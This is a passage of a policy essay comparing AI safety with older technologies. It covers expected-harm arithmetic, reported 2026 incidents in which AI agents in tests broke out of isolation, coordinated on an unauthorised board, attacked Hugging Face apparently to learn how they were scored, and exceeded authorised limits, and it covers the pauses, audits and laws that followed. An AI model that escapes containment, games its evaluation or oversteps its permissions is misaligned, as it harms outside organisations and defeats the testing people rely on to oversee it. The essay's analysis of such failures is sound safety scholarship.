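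The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a failure would do 1 unit of harm this year and 20 percent more each year after that, and that the chance of a failure in any year is f. The expected size of the first failure is then

f ÷ (1 − 1.2 × (1 − f))

If the chance of failure, f, is 50 percent, the expected harm from the first failure is 1.25 units. If safety work halves f to 25 percent, that expected harm doubles to 2.5 units.

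But this counts only the first failure. If developers carry on after each failure, the total expected harm over ten years is about 13 units without the safety work and 6.5 with it. The conclusion therefore depends on whether developers stop after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that looking only at the first failure can mislead. They describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and suppose that we can save only the village. Saving it makes his first successful attack bigger, but we should obviously save it. They reply that the later disasters are less certain with AI, and that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

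In this reply, they rely on people learning from small disasters, but elsewhere they doubt that learning can keep up with AI, because safety measures depend on fallible people, near-perfect safety gets harder with each improvement, and protection has to fall behind only briefly for harm to occur. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't establish that a serious failure is certain. If safety work has a fair chance of preventing one altogether, the first step of the argument fails.

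Safety work can backfire even without such certainty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can raise the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This applies Peltzman's argument about drivers to companies, and a company racing a close rival may well respond to safety improvements more like a Formula One driver than a commuter.

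### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* (2026), Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI named its own models as the source five days later. OpenAI had discovered its models' role only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, so Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did.

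METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This fits LeCun's point that clever systems needn't want to dominate anyone, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face.

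Anthropic disclosed its cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The public learned of the earliest tests at least three months after they took place.

Later reports described more incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. In September, Reuters reported that the repository attack came before the one on Hugging Face, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

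These incidents were less serious than a chemical plant leak or a plane crash, and the known damage was to computer systems. They are the sort of survivable failure that Rohin Shah hoped would come first. But the harm fell on organisations that had neither built nor bought the agents, so it was an externality, and customers could not have prevented it by choosing another product. It also began before ordinary adoption, during the advance testing that Crawford took as a sign of progress. The obstacles that slow the adoption of a new product, such as reorganising a workplace or getting a regulator's approval, don't slow an agent that escapes from a test.

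Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, called the Hugging Face attack a wake-up call. He said that agents had been willing to cheat and deceive in controlled tests for months, and that people needed to prevent such attacks instead of cleaning up afterwards. LeCun disagreed, and told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He thought the agents did what they were built to do, and that better security would have prevented the incidents.

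The journalist Eoin Higgins largely agrees with LeCun. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he says that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, and that frightened commentators repeated the industry's story about how powerful its products are. Companies do gain from looking powerful, so his warning is worth taking seriously, but it explains some of the language in the headlines better than it explains METR's count of agents and messages.

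LeCun and Higgins may well be right that the restrictions were inadequate. But if ordinary precautions would have been enough, one of the world's best-funded AI companies failed to take them. That counts against the view that ordinary engineering will make AI safe without outside pressure. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, largely shares LeCun's diagnosis but reaches a different conclusion. She wrote on LinkedIn that calling an agent reckless shifts the blame away from the organisation that designed it and failed to contain it. She therefore wants compulsory testing before release, a duty to report incidents, and liability for foreseeable harm.

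Kapoor and Narayanan describe their position as a middle ground between two views. People in computer security see a containment problem, while many in AI safety see agents whose aims have gone wrong and expect this to get harder to detect. The two groups could both be right about Hugging Face, just as a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light both contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

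### Pauses, promises and laws

The table lists the main steps companies and governments took in response in 2026. Its last column is a judgment about their motives, which outsiders can't observe directly.

| Step | Before or after harm | Likely driver |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Before the known break-ins | Competition |
| EU can fine makers of general-purpose AI (August) | Parliament passed the law before, the power began after | Law |
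| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and tests (August and September) | After | Conscience, reputation and fear of liability |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | After earlier break-ins, before this model's release | Conscience and reputation |
| White House accord (September) | After | Politics and reputation |

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported in February that it had removed this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could reasonably say that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to a careless one. This is the same problem as that of the ten countries, each of which would do the right thing only if the others did. Competition drove this step more clearly than any of the others, and the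 step weakened a safeguard.

After the break-ins, both companies accepted delays that must have cost them money. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes slow down for safety when no law forces them to. OpenAI soon resumed training, which is evidence against the idea that a first failure ends progress.

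On September 20 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within about five days, much faster than it had responded in July. It then announced a far wider pause covering its most capable models. So the company had become better at noticing an escape, but two months of fixes hadn't prevented one.

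A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its users had authorised. This is the best example from 2026 of a company acting before a particular product hurt anyone, and Pinker could fairly cite it as engineers testing a machine before putting it to use. The view that market pressure makes AI safe also predicts this decision, because business customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It would be more impressive if OpenAI had held back a model that customers liked and that endangered only people who weren't customers.

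Scientists in other fields have sometimes acted on conscience earlier. Nielsen's 2025 essay describes *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Several researchers working towards mirror life explained the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work before anyone had made such an organism. Unlike AI companies, which have investors and rivals, these researchers and the biologists at Asilomar had little to sell.

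On September 29 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes say it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. By contrast, Illinois has an audit law that is binding on the companies it covers.

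Audits are worth asking for, but their value depends on how rigorous they are and what they cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. It proposes four levels of audit. The best current practice reaches only the first, and nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two. The highest level would rule out serious deception by the company. The paper also recommends that auditors examine how companies use AI internally, since a model can do harm without being sold. An audit of finished products alone would have missed the tests behind the Hugging Face attack.

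Brundage and colleagues worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit, and suggest exploring other ways to pay them. The steamboat inspectors of 1838, whom the boat owners paid, are a good reason to take this concern seriously. Insurers could instead provide some of the pressure for safety, as they did with factory boilers. But some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and they would have no reason to inspect risks they don't cover.

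The European Union acted furthest in advance. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, has put duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is more. The attack on Hugging Face happened three weeks before that power began. According to The National Law Review, a change that took effect on July 27 delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Hatz notes that the Act borrows from product safety law, so it tests whether institutions built for older technologies can manage AI, though it is too early to know the result.

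### Where the comparison with earlier technologies fails

The break-ins have a lot in common with older accidents. Barriers that were supposed to be separate failed together, a company's mistake hurt outsiders, and the strongest response came after the harm. A chatbot that insults its users or a taxi that injures a pedestrian is also a familiar problem, of a type that companies, courts and regulators have a decent record of handling. For products like these, LeCun's comparison with aircraft seems reasonable.

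The biggest difference between AI and a jet is in testing. Engineers who tested the Comet's fuselage in a tank of water didn't have to worry that it would find out what they were measuring. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, apparently to learn how the test would score them. A system that can work out how its developers are judging it may pass without being safe, and it may do harm during the test. Pinker's argument relies heavily on engineers testing machines before using them, so this problem weakens it more than any story about a flooded town does.

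On an aircraft carrier, one sailor may notice what another has missed, partly because they have different training and experience. AI agents can also check each other, but agents built on the same model can share the same fault. One copy may then miss what another missed, much as the same faulty oil plug can disable every engine it is fitted to. The failures of the 700 agents that joined the July attack were not independent of each other.

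AI products are also harder to withdraw. Airlines can ground an aircraft within hours, because each one is a large object with a known owner. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, as OpenAI did with its training runs, but once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can collect all the copies. Hatz lists related differences from nuclear technology. AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and therefore hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. A copied file contains no material comparable to uranium that inspectors could look for.

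AI also changes faster than aircraft do. Brundage and colleagues say an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. An airliner stays much the same for decades, so investigators have time to learn from a crash and apply the lesson to the rest of the fleet. AI developers may have replaced a model before anyone has finished investigating it. They can apply what they learned to the next model, but they also have to check whether the lesson still holds.
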